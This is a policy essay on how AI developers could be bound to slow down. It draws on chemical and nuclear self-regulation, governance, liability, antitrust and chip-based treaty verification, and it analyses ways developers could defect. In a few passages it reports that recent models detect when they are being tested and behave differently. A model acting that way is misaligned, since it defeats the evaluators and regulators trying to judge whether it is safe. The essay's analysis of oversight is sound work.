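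OpenAI accepted a smaller restriction in June, when it delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and supplied the model only to a few vetted partners. The government had not ordered the delay, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like the government choosing the customers.

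The courts may issue a harsher order. Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a halt to further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. They also want to stop OpenAI from creating models that can improve themselves until it can ensure that those models will be aligned with human values. If the states win, OpenAI will have to stop work that it considers essential to its future. Anthropic's October draft, as first written, might have prevented a state court from ordering OpenAI to stop.

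## What makes companies keep costly promises

A commitment device is an arrangement that makes breaking a promise more expensive than keeping it. Suppose a developer has promised to delay its next model by six weeks but would earn an extra $2 billion by breaking the promise. A penalty will deter it only if the penalty multiplied by the chance that somebody notices exceeds $2 billion. If outsiders would notice half the time, the penalty has to be above $4 billion. SB 53's fines are far too small for that, so a planner counting on the delay needs a much stronger device.

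Two older industries, chemicals and nuclear power, tried to police themselves after disasters, and researchers have had decades to study the results.

### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people didn't distinguish between companies, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In 1989 the industry's US trade association made all its members adopt a code called Responsible Care.

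The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. It required companies to keep reducing their waste without specifying by how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress. The association could expel members that ignored the code but hadn't expelled any, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

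King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the code worked. They used the emissions reports that US factories must file, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and products.

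The companies that joined polluted more than normal for their size and products, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about saying the code did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at the members would have seen steady progress and might have credited the code.

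King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined to hide their carelessness. Membership made careful and careless companies look alike, and the careless ones had the most to gain from that.

Later studies had more data and corrected for the fact that companies chose whether to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that the code raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by 15.9 per cent, compared with similar plants outside it. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that the code prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A different statistical method put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents, so its size is uncertain.

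The two results may be compatible. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. The code may have helped companies with a problem they already wanted to solve. An AI developer similarly has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying its models, but most of the benefit of a slower race goes to other people.

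In 2005 the association began to require outside certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. A possible reason, according to an earlier draft of the emissions study, is that a company could pass the audit by having a system for setting and reviewing its goals, without reaching any particular level of emissions. By 2002, laws also covered 75 per cent of what the code had originally asked for, up from 13 per cent in 1988, which left less for certification to improve.

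The code did help its members in another way. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its programme. A code can therefore pay for itself by protecting a shared reputation, even if members pollute as much as before.

AI companies' safety frameworks resemble Responsible Care in its early years, since each company writes its own framework and mostly judges its own compliance. A voluntary scheme can also do harm if officials treat it as a substitute for law. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling describes how US electric utilities adopted a voluntary plan for storing coal ash, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating the storage. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of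 the waste.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators feared that one more accident anywhere would close all their plants. Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this fear. It quotes a speech in which one utility's chief executive told the others that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee" (quoted in Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*).

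INPO inspects every nuclear site in the country every two years. About 20 people, many on loan from other utilities, spend five to six weeks on each inspection, including two weeks at the plant. INPO grades the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the heads of all the utilities in a private room and shows them everyone's grades, a method one of them described to Rees as "management by embarrassment". A chief executive whose plant gets a 4 must explain it at the meeting, and a 5 triggers a shutdown.

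Embarrassment alone was not always enough to make companies comply. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO found managers unwilling to enforce its standards, and a year later it again found serious problems. A stern letter and a private meeting with the chief executive also failed. The owner's board forced out the company's top managers only after an industry panel had harshly criticised them.

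INPO tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant, about serious problems. King and Lenox report that one such warning led to a shutdown. Insurance also puts pressure on plants. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among its ways of holding plants to account. Devanney, who writes in favour of nuclear power, claims that a US plant could hardly get insurance without belonging to INPO. He adds that federal law makes the plants each other's insurers, so each would pay for a disaster at another.

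There is good evidence that the nuclear plants improved. They ran at less than 50 per cent of capacity in the early 1970s and almost 91 per cent in 2010, and unplanned outages became rarer after Three Mile Island. It is harder to say how much INPO contributed, because the federal regulator also changed its methods, larger companies bought up plants, and every operator belonged to INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare. Lochbaum (2008) cites outages of more than a year at plants such as Davis-Besse in Ohio as evidence that INPO didn't always enforce its standards in time.

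Utilities also had little to gain from pushing a plant beyond its safe limits when regulators set the price of electricity to cover reasonable costs. Taylor and Wolak worry that this is changing as more plants sell at market prices. A nuclear plant cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to run, and power usually sold for $50 to $60, but in Texas the price reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011. An owner who postponed a safety shutdown until after such a spike could earn about 75 times the usual margin.

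| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 companies | 26 utilities | A handful at the frontier |
| Who checks | Each company checks itself | Visiting teams, including staff of other utilities | Mostly the company, with some evaluators it has chosen |
| Penalty | Expulsion, never used | Low grades, dearer insurance, a report to the regulator | Bad publicity, and small fines in some states |
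| Gain from cutting corners | Lower costs | Small while regulators set prices | Possibly the lead |

A disaster at one frontier developer could bring restrictions on all of them, and there are few enough of them to meet in one room. But utilities could lend one another inspectors because they rarely competed for customers, whereas an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see secrets worth billions. AI developers also have no regulator with clear powers to close them down.

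Secrecy was an awkward part of INPO's success. At first INPO sent its reports to the whole industry, and Rees found their wording so tactful that he thought the inspectors were softening their criticism. INPO later showed each report only to the plant's owner, and Ellis says discussions then became more candid. AI evaluators might learn more if they too showed each report only to the developer concerned, but this would leave the public much less informed.

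### Boards and owners

A company can bind itself by giving power to people who don't profit from its growth. OpenAI put a non-profit board in charge of its business and capped investors' returns, so that the non-profit would receive any profit above the cap. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

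The directors did not say they were trying to slow AI development, so the episode is only indirect evidence of what would happen if a board ordered a pause. But it suggests that a board's legal powers are worth little if the staff and the main supplier of computing power can leave together.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on returns, which made winning the race more valuable to its investors. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint directors. OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control but dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general also obtained a safety committee with the power to halt a release, and a rule that directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. These terms are stronger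 than an ordinary company policy because state officials negotiated them and can go to court to enforce them.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, would face a similar test if those directors ordered a pause that the founders and staff opposed. Anthropic listed its stock in November 2026, but outside shareholders are less of a threat than at most public companies because the founders hold a majority of the votes. Investors angry about a pause can't replace the directors, but outsiders also can't do much if the founders want to end a pause early.

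The listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue. Under Delaware law, they can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its interests if they hold 2 per cent of its shares, or $2 million worth once the shares are listed. At Anthropic's offering price, 2 per cent was worth about $30 billion. Many more investors can now bring a case, but judges give directors wide latitude, and investors can sue whether they object to a pause or want a longer one.

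### Employees

Employees can punish a company for breaking its word because good researchers are scarce and see dangerous results before outsiders do. OpenAI's staff showed this leverage in 2023, though they used it to restore a chief executive rather than to enforce a promise.

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and some resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. The protest had forced Google to give up revenue, but keeping the promise in force required continued pressure, and by 2025 rivals were selling to the military.

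The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 put less pressure on employers because it asked governments to act. Its signatories also want different things. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees roughly a 40 per cent chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. If a company broke a promise to slow down, Thomas might see that as a reason to resign and Ball might not. A letter in which researchers said exactly what would make them stop work would put more pressure on employers.

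The letter did give politicians a way to press the companies. Senator Sanders cited it when he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg. He quoted each company's promise to pause and threatened action in the Senate.

A resignation hurts a company more if the person who leaves can explain why. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, with their shares at stake. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign in 2024, and OpenAI abandoned the practice once it became public. SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. But resignations remove the people most likely to object next time.

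On 24 November 2026 Axios reported on fears among AI companies' staff about unreleased models. Such reports can alert regulators months before a release. Readers can't examine the models to tell which fears are justified, but an embedded evaluator could.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes carelessness more expensive by requiring a company to pay for the harm it does. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on the clean-up and agreed to pay $900 million to settle civil claims. In 1992 it introduced a new company-wide safety system, and it later reported no spills from its ships between 2006 and 2009. Congress had also tightened the law in 1990, so the improvement can't be credited to liability alone. The courts were also slow. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, which the Supreme Court cut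 to about $500 million in 2008, 19 years after the spill.

The threat of liability is weakest for the worst disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. If a developer worth $1.5 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most 15 per cent of it. It would therefore have too little reason to prevent such a disaster, even if the courts were certain to find it responsible. Laws that limit liability, such as the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, would weaken the incentive further.

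Insurance can help because an insurer charges for risk before anything goes wrong, and may refuse to cover a company that won't allow inspections. A shared pool would go further. If each of five developers had to contribute $10 billion after a disaster at any of them, each would want to know how the others were testing their models. But insurers would struggle to set premiums because there is no record of AI catastrophes. They would also cap their payments, so they would have little reason to care how far losses exceeded the cap.

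### Customers and investors

Large customers could write a developer's promises into their contracts. For example, a bank might reserve the right to stop paying if an outside evaluator reports that the developer has broken its safety policy. Responsible Care similarly told its members to audit their suppliers and customers. But customers don't see training runs, and most of them want the next model sooner. The largest customers may even demand fewer constraints, as the US military did in its dispute with Anthropic.

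Investors can punish a company for breaking a promise only if they expected the company to keep it. Otherwise, they have already allowed for the broken promise in the share price. For example, the asset manager Invesco told clients after Amodei's September essay that it doubted the companies would slow down. It saw no change in Anthropic's investment plans and thought any pause might last only a few weeks.

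A fund that owns a slice of the whole economy can't escape a catastrophe by selling one company's shares, which gives it some reason to favour caution. But it also owns chipmakers, power companies and data centres. Invesco warned that a lasting slowdown could leave the industry with too much computing capacity and spread losses through the stock market. The fund would bear those losses soon, while the catastrophe might never happen.

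### Pledges that wait for rivals

A company that fears slowing down alone can sign a pledge that takes effect only when enough rivals have signed. In the case of two companies, if the rival signs and keeps the pledge, both hold back. If the rival refuses, both race, as they would have anyway. Signing is therefore safe, even for a company that distrusts its rival.

Governments often write treaties that take effect only once enough countries have ratified them, with mixed results. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough rich countries to account for 55 per cent of all rich countries' carbon dioxide emissions. It came into force in 2005 even though the United States had refused to ratify it. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries and has still not come into force.

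AI developers would face the same choice about how many companies must sign before an agreement takes effect. If five companies are each 80 per cent likely to sign, and decide independently, the chance that all five sign is only 33 per cent. The chance that at least three sign is 94 per cent, but a threshold of three might leave two companies free to race.

Once the pledge takes effect, a company may still be tempted to cheat, so the others must be able to check that it is complying. Some promises are easier to check than others. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and behave differently, so even full access to a model may not reveal whether it is safe. A promise not to start a large training run is easier to verify, using records of chip use.

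### When slowing down together may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output, and a pact among developers to delay better models could look like one. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges in serious cases, and customers can sue for three times their losses. Good intentions may not help, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

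Nobody knows how a court would treat a pacing agreement. The law generally lets rivals share safety research and set technical standards if they don't restrict competition more than they need to. Each company can also decide on its own to slow down after seeing another do so, and companies can lobby together for a law. The legal risk is greater when they promise one another to hold back a product, as in a conditional pledge, or punish a company that doesn't. King and Lenox partly attribute the chemical association's lack of power over its members to antitrust rules. The agreements most likely to survive in court may therefore be the ones with no penalties.

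The policy analyst Samuel Hammond has proposed legal protection for AI companies that coordinate, modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act. That section allows the government to approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives the companies a legal defence against antitrust claims for actions taken under those agreements. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic. Under Hammond's version, AI companies could share safety practices, pay for independent evaluations and enforce a protocol for coordinated delays.

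The exemption would have to be narrow, because companies that may lawfully agree on when to release a model might be tempted to agree on its price too. It would also need an administration willing to approve a slowdown, which Trump's has not been, and any company could still refuse to join the agreement. A law that ordered all of them to wait would not need an exemption, because the companies would be obeying the government, not coordinating with one another.

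## Which plans still work if developers defect

Even a good commitment device will sometimes fail, so a planner needs to know which parts of a plan still work when a company breaks a constraint the plan relies on. Much depends on whether the company defects openly or secretly, because rivals and governments can respond to a refusal only if they know about it.

### Four ways of defecting

An open refusal is the easiest kind of defection to deal with. Three days after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that competition and liability already gave each company enough reason to act on safety by itself (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). Meta had promised nothing, but a company can defect from a plan it never joined if the plan needs everyone. People learn of an open refusal at once, usually before the other companies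 have given anything up. Those companies can still go ahead without the one that refused, drop the plan, or ask legislators to compel the company to take part. The refusal may also harm the plan less than it seems to, because Zuckerberg said that Meta already used the "significant majority" of its computing power for products rather than for AI that improves itself, though outsiders can't check this.

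A company can also rewrite its promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Anyone who compares the two versions will notice the change, and a law such as SB 53, which makes companies publish changes to their safety frameworks, helps people find out sooner. If the company must give six months' notice before the new version takes effect, its staff, its customers and legislators can object while the old promise still applies, instead of only complaining after it has been replaced.

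Hollow compliance means following a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Under a limit on perplexity, for example, a developer could stop exactly at the limit and put all its effort into later stages of training. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and thinks outsiders can at best notice when a company games one. An employee or embedded evaluator might find out in weeks or months, but the public might never. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests, so a developer could even pass a dangerous model in good faith. Regulators can tighten the rule or repeat the test once somebody discovers the problem, but until then other companies rely on a protection that doesn't exist.

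The most dangerous defector is a company that complies honestly until the stakes are highest and then defects. Suppose a developer has kept to a limit for three years when it realises that its next model could do the work of its whole research staff. A guaranteed penalty of $10 billion was enough to deter it when breaking the limit would have earned $2 billion, but not now that it expects to earn $500 billion. Its good record doesn't help anyone predict the change, because it had much less to gain from defecting until then. Evaluators on site might notice the breach within days, but rivals might not learn of it until the company released the model, which it might prefer to keep for its own use. A fine would come too late, and only somebody with the power to stop the training run could help.

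### How five kinds of plan hold up

| Kind of plan | Open refusal | Rewritten promise | Hollow compliance | Late breakaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause by the leading company | Fails | Ends, but the time already gained remains | Gains little time | Ends, but the time already gained remains |
| Limits agreed among companies | Lasts until the outsider catches up | Likely to unravel | Weak without inspectors | Ends when the limit matters most |
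| National law with power to block training | Holds at home but not abroad | Holds unless the legislature changes the law | Depends on the inspectors | Holds if officials can stop a training run within days |
| International agreement enforced through chips | Holds against companies | Holds unless a government withdraws | Holds for large training runs, weaker for research | Mostly holds, except where chips are hidden |
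| Plans that expect little will | Loses little | Loses little | Loses some safeguards | Keeps published research and outside defences, which may not be enough |

#### Pauses and agreements between companies

A plan in which the leading company pauses alone depends entirely on that company. The pause never starts if the company refuses, and it ends if the company rewrites its promise. A partial pause, in which research continues, may gain only days. The company is also likely to abandon the pause late, because its reasons to resume grow stronger as its rivals approach. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if every US company paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause that ends still has some value, because the company keeps the safety research it did in the meantime.

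Companies must settle on a text before they can have an agreement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span on 12 September 2026. But Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) points out that no two of their leaders proposed the same thing. Amodei offered to let evaluators in. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, referred to his July proposal for a US standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee.

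Even a written agreement of this kind could unravel quickly. Each company's restraint is conditional, so when one rewrites its promise, it gives the others a reason to do the same. If companies reported their own results, it would be hard to detect one that only appeared to comply. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI publishes perplexity scores that outsiders can't verify. If a company resumes late in the agreement, the others can threaten only to resume too, which won't deter a company that expects to be far ahead by then. Harsher penalties might require an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, has said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek one, Thomas reports.

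#### A national law

If a law lets officials block training, companies can't refuse, at least in that country. Anthropic's compliance with the export order of June 2026 suggests that such a power can work within hours or days. A company can't rewrite a statute, though it can lobby legislators to change it. But if the law only enforces a framework that the company wrote, as SB 53 does, the company can weaken its duties by revising the framework.

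If a developer breaks away late, officials need power over training and internal use as well as releases. Hassabis's proposed standards body would receive models up to 30 days before launch, so it could miss a company that kept its best model for its own research. Amodei has suggested a power to block training, which would cover that case. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report.

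#### Control of chips and data centres

An international agreement enforced through controls on chips relies least on companies' cooperation. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of SB 53's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, 16 of them would need 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one.

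A company that refused to comply or suddenly broke away could lose power to its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the operator of a monitored facility could cut the power to every chip from a single point. If a company instead pretended to comply by passing off a forbidden training run as permitted work, inspectors could detect this by rerunning some of the declared work and comparing the results.

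Chips outside the monitored facilities are the main weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and conclude that finding hidden chips is the part most likely to become impossible as dangerous models need less computing power. Satellites can find most data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because these need conspicuous cooling equipment. One image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and none below it. But a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

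Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that owners trying to hide their chips could have secret sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s would exceed the treaty's upper limit in about three days. The world has roughly 20 million advanced AI chips, and perhaps a million have no known owner.

A state could hide a large data centre much more easily than a company could, because a company would have to keep its builders, suppliers and staff quiet and hide the site from its own government too. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100 chips use about 130 megawatts, which is within the output range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that inspectors would struggle to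 find underwater data centres. But according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model.

Limits on research are harder to enforce than limits on training, because a few people with few chips can find a better method. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, some aimed at covert projects and others at organisations that have declared their work. Limits on research matter because better methods reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs, which makes hidden sites more useful.

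#### Plans that expect little will

Companies have little reason to defect from the remaining plans, which require little of them. These plans rely on safeguards that a hurried company can adopt with little time or money, published safety research, protection for whistleblowers, and defences in society at large, such as screening synthetic DNA orders and repairing software.

Some of these plans would survive any kind of defection. A company can't take back research it has published. OpenAI's report of the Brotli flaw let the tool's maintainers fix it for everyone, whatever OpenAI does next. Outside defenders can also notice what a developer misses, as Hugging Face did in July.

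Companies can adopt other safeguards without waiting for rivals. Altman says OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work will be safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a frontier model much more capable. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he also says companies needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start this kind of work. But a hurried company could write a weak safety case or ignore a strong objection to it. Whistleblowers are the main protection against that. Scher and Thiergart also include whistleblowers among the human sources that could help detect secret AI projects, and think such sources could be in place in under a year.

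But measures that a company in a hurry will accept may slow it down very little. *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that Gene Munster, an investor who remains optimistic about AI shares, compared Amodei's proposed slowdown to driving at 195 miles an hour instead of 200. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, similarly compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 near a cliff in fog. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case a 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days.

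### Four companies agree and a fifth stays out

Suppose four companies reach the same level of capability on 1 January and agree not to go further until they can monitor their models better. A fifth company, six months behind, does not join. This resembles September 2026, when Meta declined to join the other four, except that here the four have agreed on an actual limit.

The fifth company starts 7 points behind on Epoch AI's index. If it improves at the leaders' usual speed, about 14 points a year, it will reach the limit on 1 July. The four therefore gain six months in which nobody builds a more capable model. They can also move staff from capabilities to safety. If the safety work would normally take 12 months and the extra staff make it go 50% faster, it will take eight months, so three quarters of it will be done by July.

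The four may have to act before then. If their next model takes three months to train and they want it ready when the fifth company passes the limit, they must start on 1 April. The date when the fifth reaches the limit is also uncertain. It would now need a year if half of its progress had come from following the leaders' work, but only three months if AI tools doubled its speed.

The fifth company could have signed in January without having to slow down immediately, since it wouldn't reach the limit until July. Its signature would therefore have been little evidence that it was willing to stop. The fact that a follower reaches the limit later also weakens an objection from Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, who opposes limits negotiated by the leading AI companies. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote, according to Asianet Newsable.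 A capability limit lets a follower catch up, whereas a rule making every company advance at the same slow speed would preserve the leaders' advantage.

In July the four could raise their limit only as fast as the fifth company advances, instead of standing still or racing. They would lose control of the pace but still avoid racing one another. This would be hard to sustain while all five companies were level, since each would be tempted to move slightly ahead.

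A law or an international agreement would change which developer reaches the limit next.

| Who must keep to the limit | Who reaches it next | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| The four companies | The fifth company | 6 months |
| All US companies | A Chinese developer | About 7 months, or 13 to 14 if it can't follow US work closely |
| US and Chinese developers | A developer in another country | Perhaps two years |
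| Developers everywhere | A hidden project | As long as inspectors can find hidden chips |

If the fifth company is American, a national law would stop it at the limit too. With Chinese developers seven months behind, the law might gain only one more month. It would gain much more if ChinaTalk is right about how far those developers depend on American work. The two-year figure is based on Scher and colleagues' estimate of how long the next country would need to catch up if the United States and China both stopped.

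Export controls on chips would slow the fifth company if it were abroad, but they wouldn't remove the chips it already had. Suppose it planned to train its next model on 100,000 chips for three months and could get only 50,000. The run would take six months, so the company would pass the limit three months later than planned.

Laws and treaties also take time. A bill that took a year to pass would come into force after the fifth company had exceeded the limit. The four companies' restraint may therefore be most valuable for giving a legislature time to act, if the companies use those six months to support the bill.

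### Losing value gradually

The agreement among the four companies loses value gradually as companies defect, unlike a plan that becomes worthless once any company does. When the fifth company stays out, the four still gain six months, and everyone, including the fifth, can still use whatever safety research they publish.

Suppose one plan is worth 10 if all five companies comply and nothing otherwise, while another is worth 1.6 for each company that complies, up to a maximum of 8. If each company is 90 per cent likely to comply, and they decide independently, all five will comply only 59 per cent of the time. The first plan is then worth 5.9 on average and the second 7.2. If each company is 99 per cent likely to comply, the first plan is better, at 9.5 against 7.9.

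Planners can make a plan less fragile by putting the lasting measures first. If companies publish safety research, install monitoring and agree to inspections in the first year, a defection in the third year undoes less of the plan than if they had put off these measures until they reached the limit.

### Whether governments are any more willing

Critics of compulsion can fairly say that it relies on governments, instead of companies, to accept costly constraints. A government that slowed AI development might give up economic growth, tax revenue and military advantage. Asianet Newsable reports that Trump has called fears that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026) quotes Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates as saying that no government is ready for the changes AI will bring.

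Governments can defect in all the ways companies can. They may refuse to sign a treaty, repeal a law, or appoint too few inspectors to enforce one. At the peak, a government might take the most capable model for its own armed forces. Amodei seems to share this worry. According to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик"*, he thinks a broad international pause is unlikely soon because compliance would be hard to verify and some party might break it.

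A law would still cover every company in the country, including the most reluctant one. The voluntary pledge described earlier had a one-in-three chance of binding all five companies, so a law with a 40 per cent chance of passing would be more likely to bind them all. Legislators also don't lose sales when a model is late, and voters may reward them for caution.

The advantage is smaller between countries. Two governments that each fear the other's AI are much like two rival companies, but no higher authority can compel them. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues therefore relies on inspections, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of forbidden projects. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out. These measures discourage defection, but some governments must still be willing to impose them. A planner should list that willingness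 as an enabling condition, as they would a company's.

### What regulators can't know

Regulators depend on companies for information about their models. Rost argues that oversight works only if the overseer can evaluate what it oversees. In the account of accountability he uses, the overseer must be able to see what a company does, make the company justify it, and impose consequences. A regulator with the power to block a model could do the last two and still be unable to tell whether the model is dangerous.

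Lawmakers can reduce the information that a regulator needs. Inspectors can enforce a cap on computing power by counting chips and hours, without understanding the model. A law can also put the burden of proof on developers, who then can't release a model until they have shown that it is safe. Under such a law, a company that withholds information delays its own product. Anthropic's October draft would instead have required the Commerce Department to prove the danger in court.

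The US Food and Drug Administration puts the burden of proof on makers of medical devices. Rost reports that by early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI. Reviewers may have held back devices they couldn't assess, or few makers may have applied.

Companies would probably lobby harder against a law that made them prove their models are safe, and a cautious regulator might block harmless models. Such a law also wouldn't help with models that behave well only during tests. A cap on computing power is more reliable in that case, though computing power is a cruder measure of danger.

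### If the problem is hard

Plans that assume little willingness to accept constraints may not be enough. If making very capable AI safe takes decades of research, safeguards that are easy to adopt and a few extra weeks won't help much. Scher and colleagues think the only acceptable course is to prevent superintelligence until researchers have solved the main problems.

But a stronger plan may have little chance of adoption. Suppose light safeguards have an 80 per cent chance of adoption but work only if the problem is easy. An international halt works whether the problem is easy or hard, but has a 10 per cent chance of adoption. The table shows the chance of a good outcome under two views of the problem.

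| What people pursue | Equally likely to be easy or hard | 95% likely to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap safeguards only | 40% | 4% |
| International halt only | 10% | 10% |
| Both | 46% | 14% |
| Both, if the safeguards halve the halt's chance of adoption | 43% | 9% |

Pursuing both the safeguards and the halt is best as long as neither gets in the way of the other. The last row covers the possibility that cheap safeguards make legislators complacent, as the voluntary coal-ash plan did with the Environmental Protection Agency. Even then, someone who thinks the problem is as likely to be easy as hard should pursue both, though someone who is nearly sure it is hard would do slightly better to concentrate on the halt. Much of the disagreement between supporters of modest and ambitious plans may therefore stem from different views about how hard the problem is and whether small measures use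 up political will.

### Whether planning for defection invites it

Preparing for defection could make it more likely. A company may feel less bound by an agreement if the others have already planned for its departure. The risk is greatest when the fallback lets every company relax its safeguards. Under the competitor clause in OpenAI's framework, for example, the careless rival faces no penalty, and a company that already wants to weaken its own safeguards gains an excuse.

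A fallback can also make the defector worse off. The four companies in the example could agree in advance that if one of them broke away, the other three would give regulators the evidence and support an immediate order to stop it. A company thinking of leaving would then expect a faster response. Jointly refusing to do business with a defector might also deter companies from leaving, but could break antitrust law.

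The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers some reassurance. It allows a country to withdraw with three months' notice, yet of the about 190 countries that have joined since 1968, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Most of those countries had little wish to build nuclear weapons, so keeping them in the treaty was much easier than it would be to keep AI developers in an agreement when they all want the most capable model. A notice period could still help by giving the other parties time to respond before a company left. Inspectors would have to make sure that the company didn't train beyond the limit during that period.
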